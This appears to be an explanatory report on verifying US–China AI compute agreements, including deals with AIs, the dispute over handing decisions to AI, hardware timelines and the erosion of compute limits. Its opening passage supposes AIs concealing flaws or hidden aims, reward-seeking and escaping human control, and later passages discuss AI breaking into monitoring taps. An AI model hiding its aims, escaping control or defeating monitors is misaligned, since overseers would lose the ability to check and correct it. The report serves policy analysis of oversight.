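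The AI also has good reasons to distrust the offer. It isn't a legal person and can't sue, and by default it forgets the negotiation while the developer keeps whatever the AI revealed. Researchers train models on invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did to find out whether o3 was seeking reward. Such tests are useful, but they could make a genuine offer look like another test. Redwood Research suggests building a record of kept promises and paying the AI immediately when people can confirm that it helped.

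People face a similar problem, because they may be unable to tell whether the AI has disclosed every flaw or only the ones it could do without. Most of the money would therefore stay in escrow until better tools could settle the question. A model with no hidden aims might also claim to have some because it had read about such bargains. Under a related emergency provision in Plan A, people should be ready to trade with an AI that escapes instead of treating it only as an enemy.

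### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

AIs could gain control of verification without a secret deal if people gave it to them. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Much like advocates of self-driving cars, they reason that if AI is clearly better than people at preventing deaths, keeping people in charge leads to more deaths.

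Other AI leaders had already objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Axios that people who work on AI safety extremely commonly expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

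Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and he wanted people to supervise AI that builds its own successors. He also accused rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they build, and *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed.

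Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. In February, for example, he said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they decide less well than AI would.

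The distinction between governing and completing a task is hard to apply to treaty inspection. An AI that reads a sampled request and answers "permitted" or "forbidden" is completing a task. If officials accepted every verdict and imposed sanctions automatically, the same AI would in effect be deciding whether a country had broken the treaty. Plan A would eventually go further and give trusted AIs control of nuclear weapons, so that they could refuse an order from someone attempting a coup. Human leaders would still make everyday policy, but they could no longer overrule the AIs on the use of nuclear weapons.

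## How long it takes to build, and how long it keeps working

If people must install monitoring before AI systems become able to make deals that nobody can check, the time it takes to build matters as much as the design. AI will keep improving in the meantime, so equipment that takes two years to build will have to monitor systems far more capable than the ones its engineers tested it on. A training limit that looks strict at signing may also allow dangerous models by the time inspectors can enforce it.

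### Time and money

According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the proposal, the verification technology would take one to two years to develop. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's internal links would cost 0.2% to 1.5% of its price, which could account for most or all of that added cost.

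Once secure taps and optical switches have been developed, factories would have to make enough of them in the time available, and Cankaya lists manufacturing as an open question. Crews would then have to install the devices, and each government would have to satisfy itself that the other had not tampered with them.

The nuclear precedent was slow. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, but it came into force only in 1990, two years after scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Amodo Design cites that joint experiment as a model for verifying AI limits. Much of the delay was political, and governments that were frightened enough could move faster.

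The main constraint is probably a shortage of specialists, not money. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and calls even that count optimistic. They also lack hardware for experiments. One current AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and a good cluster for prototypes tens of millions. AI companies could easily lend hardware on this scale, but training more specialists would take longer.

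### How far the engineers have got

Amodo Design has graded the 17 engineering workstreams that Plan A's taps and replay system need. *Fides*, an open-source testbed for some of the same ideas, gives the totals as four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These add up to 18, not 17, so at least one number must be wrong, but most of the workstreams either have not started or are not on track. The table lists the workstreams for which *Fides* or Lucid Computing reports a grade.

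| Grade | Workstreams |
|---|---|
| Active | Replay algorithms; ways to handle differences between reruns |
| Uncertain | Memory wipes |
| Not on track | Security of the replay servers; reporting of results; tap installation; physical security and audits; detection of hidden signals |
| Not started | New kinds of tap and bandwidth limits; fully reproducible inference software; reproducible network traffic; hostile testing of replay |

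The algorithms are furthest along. Most of the work needed to stop a determined state from evading them is behind schedule, and some of it has not started.

*Fides* shows how much a programmer can do without hardware. In one test, a simulated data centre hides a training step among its inference work. The expected chance of catching it is about 46% in one reporting period and more than 99.7% over ten. But the program generates the activity records instead of reading them from real chips, so the test mainly confirms the sampling arithmetic. Six of the 17 workstreams are entirely physical, and software like this can't advance them.

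The pilots use real hardware on a small scale. Amodo Design's pilot covers one rack of H200s. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on two servers with eight H100s each. Lucid will try to verify where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The research institute that hosts the servers will attack the system with forged certificates, false power readings, replaced firmware and physical tampering. Lucid cannot review the attack plan in advance.

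One of the project's targets is to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%. That would be useful, but too imprecise for a strict treaty. In a cluster of 10,000 H100s, a 10% error could conceal the work of 1,000 H100s, enough to reach the MIRI agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 39 days.

Lucid Computing says that its system is not ready for a treaty and that nobody knows how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. A pilot of this length that began in the summer of 2026 would end around the start of 2028. Engineers would then have to adapt the results to newer hardware, since some companies already train on Nvidia's GB300, which is from the generation after the H100.

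### A programme to speed it up

IFP recommends a consortium of companies, philanthropists and government. Industry would lead it jointly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The consortium would set deadlines, lend hardware to researchers, build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could check, and decide which claims matter most. Amodo Design has asked companies and governments for this last kind of guidance, because some tools can check only one kind of claim and engineers could waste a year building tools for a rule nobody adopts.

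The US military's research agency, DARPA, would build complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation would pay for the underlying science. IFP argues that industry will not do this alone because the technology is too far from making money.

It also recommends prizes. An earlier series of competitions, the ZPrize, paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average speeds rose by 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category, and by as much as 150 times in one category. If zkLLM's proofs became ten times faster, a verifier could check ten times as many samples on the same chips.

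A more ambitious competition would give each team a small cluster and have the teams sign mock agreements. The organisers would reward teams for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. Even this would be a milder test than a real treaty, since IFP doubts that any competition could match the best state intelligence services.

With the programme under American leadership, China may distrust equipment that the US government helped to build. IFP accepts this risk for the sake of speed. That choice makes sense for published designs, which Chinese engineers could study and rebuild, but less sense for finished devices, because having a device ready early doesn't help if one side won't install it.

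### What inspectors could do at once

Two governments that wanted an agreement next month would have to rely mainly on people. Inspectors could count chips, seal racks, and install cameras and ordinary power meters. They could also unplug the back-end network cables and check that nobody reconnected them. IFP expects an agreement today would need large-scale inspections or even shutting down data centres, with intelligence agencies looking for undeclared sites.

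Up to 30 resident inspectors were allowed at Votkinsk. Putting that many at each of the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks would take about 2,600 people. If each earned $130,000 a year, the top of the range for nuclear and chemical inspectors, their salaries would total about $340 million a year. But those sites have only 44% of the world's AI compute. The rest is in smaller buildings, so full coverage would take more than twice as many people.

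Guards are good at enforcing crude rules, such as keeping a rack switched off, but they can't see whether a working rack is serving customers or helping to train a model. IFP therefore warns that without better technology, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it.

Such crude rules would be very expensive. Suppose the two sides switched off 10 million H100-equivalents, half of the world stock assumed in the earlier examples. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the lost computing time would be worth about $175 billion a year. A $5 billion monitoring system that let those chips return to permitted work would pay for itself in less than two weeks. The rental price would change if half the world's chips went idle, but waiting for a crisis before building the system would probably cost more than it saved.

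### How fast AI improves in the meantime

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete on half its attempts, measured in the hours they take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

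If the trend held, the time horizon would double five times in eighteen months, the length of Lucid's pilot. It would grow by a factor of 32, to about 860 hours, or more than five months of full-time work.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. IFP uses METR's longer-run figure of roughly seven months. METR (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The table starts from 27 hours in each case, although METR measured the three rates on different sets of tasks.

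| Building time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 90 hours | 270 hours | 460 hours |
| 18 months | 160 hours | 860 hours | 1,900 hours |
| 24 months | 290 hours | 2,700 hours | 8,000 hours |

These figures are weak evidence about work that is hard to grade. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction takes similar judgement, so a secret project might still depend on good human researchers for some time.

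AI has progressed fastest on tasks where it can check for itself whether it has succeeded, and breaking into monitoring equipment such as a network tap is one of them. The equipment's software will therefore probably face much stronger attackers when it enters service than it did in the pilots.

AI can also help build the equipment. Suppose a two-year programme consists of a year of software work followed by a year of physical work, and AI makes the software work five times faster. The programme then takes 14.4 months instead of 24. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 430 hours when the programme finishes, instead of 2,700. But even if the software took no time, the physical work would still take a year.

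AI may already be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase.

Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no speed-up as of August. A government that wanted to limit automated research would need better access than this to know when a company had exceeded the limit.

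### When the equipment would be needed

In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate of the end of 2028 for full automation of AI research. By November the group had moved its forecasts earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

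Other forecasts put automation later. IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), assuming this happens this century, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. This milestone is broader than automating AI research, and the panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's advances.

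If a two-year programme began in January 2027, the equipment would be ready in January 2029. That would be too late if the AI Futures Project is right, and early if Erdil is. But Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Even a government that accepted only this figure would have good reason to start now, because building too late could make an agreement impossible, which is worse than wasting a few billion dollars by building too early.

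### How long a compute limit lasts

A limit on training computation weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose developers need *g* times less computation each year to reach a given capability. A model that takes *C*₀ operations to train today will take *C*₀/*g* after one year and *C*₀/*g*² after two. After *t* years it will take

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ.

If training efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, governments would have to halve the limit every ln 2 / ln *g* years to keep banning the same model. With the threefold annual gain that Scher and colleagues cite for their treaty, that is every 7.6 months.

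IFP suggests that the gain may be at least tenfold a year. That figure includes better training algorithms, better data, further training and better ways of using a finished model. At that rate, the limit would have to halve every 3.6 months. No treaty body could renegotiate that often, so the governments would need to agree on a schedule of automatic cuts or set the first limit very low.

The next table shows how many H100s a hidden project would need to run for a year to match a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today. Each chip performs about 9.4 × 10²¹ operations a year at 30% of its peak speed. The slowest rate of algorithmic progress is for a world where restrictions on research hold back new algorithms.

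| Years from now | Gain of 1.5 times a year | Gain of 3 times a year | Gain of 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,700 | 10,700 | 10,700 |
| 1 | 7,100 | 3,600 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 4,700 | 1,200 | 110 |
| 3 | 3,200 | 400 | 11 |
| 5 | 1,400 | 44 | Less than 1 |

With a threefold annual gain, a project that needs 10,700 chips today would need only about 400 in three years. Those chips would use about 0.6 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could supply without attracting attention. The last figure in the table is unrealistic because tenfold annual gains are unlikely to continue for five years on the same task, and a single chip would not have enough memory to train a large model.

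Small legal clusters would become a problem too. The MIRI agreement leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored because they would need more than six years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after about 1.7 years such a group could match that run with one year of computing.

The same formula gives a rough expiry date for an agreement. If a dangerous run needs *N*₀ chips today and the verifier can find any cluster larger than *D* chips, the agreement holds for

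*t* = ln(*N*₀ / *D*) / ln *g* years.

Suppose the dangerous run takes 10²⁷ operations, which would keep about 107,000 H100s busy for a year. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters of around 10,000 chips. The agreement would then last 2.2 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or one year if it improves tenfold. If inspectors could find clusters of 1,000 chips, it would last 4.3 years at the slower rate and two years at the faster one.

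Slowing algorithmic progress would help more. If the annual gain fell from a factor of three to a factor of 1.5, the agreement would last 5.8 years even if inspectors got no better at finding chips. But limits on research are the hardest to verify.

A compute limit might slow this progress by itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) raises the possibility that some better algorithms emerge only when developers train at larger scales. If developers can't scale up, they may not find the improvements that would undermine the limit. Davidson is uncertain about this, and takes METR's finding that no bottlenecks are in sight as evidence against it.

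How much the erosion matters depends on the agreement's aim. The MIRI agreement is meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous system, so it fails when a small hidden cluster can build one. Plan A mainly needs secret projects to stay behind the legal ones, which also benefit from better algorithms. But according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, the plan assumes about ten years before hidden compute becomes a serious threat. Ten years of threefold annual gains from better algorithms would make each hidden chip as useful as about 59,000 are today, so Plan A depends on slowing the spread of new algorithms as well as on counting chips.

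### What companies have said

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. More than 1,300 people signed the letter. IFP points out that it did not justify its claims in detail or describe what pacing would involve. IFP's version of pacing would set thresholds for the riskiest automated research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move staff and chips to safety work or to ordinary AI products.

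Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, formerly head of Google DeepMind, have suggested they would support managing the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue, and the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

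In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 2% of the time METR's time horizon takes to double. One company's delay therefore can't replace an agreement, though it may make it easier for others to announce similar steps.

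### What the two governments have agreed

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The White House said the dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House did not define an incident.

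The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released afterwards included that agreement, according to Voice of America's November report on the talks.

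None of these accounts of the official texts mentions verification measures, such as chip declarations, inspections or joint tests of equipment. The incident channel could help in a crisis, but it relies on each government to report what it knows.

American officials may also resist going further. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". His position does not necessarily rule out verification, since two countries can inspect each other without a global regulator, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty.

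IFP proposes using the dialogue to compare guidelines for automated AI research and to discuss which verification tools each side might accept. The governments could do this without committing to any limit. Kokotajlo now favours a different order, in which the United States first regulates its own companies and then invites China to match the rules. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%.

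Other countries would eventually have to join. The White House has said that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand, and American companies also use data centres abroad. If inspectors visited only sites in the United States and China, either side could move forbidden work to a third country without hiding any chips.
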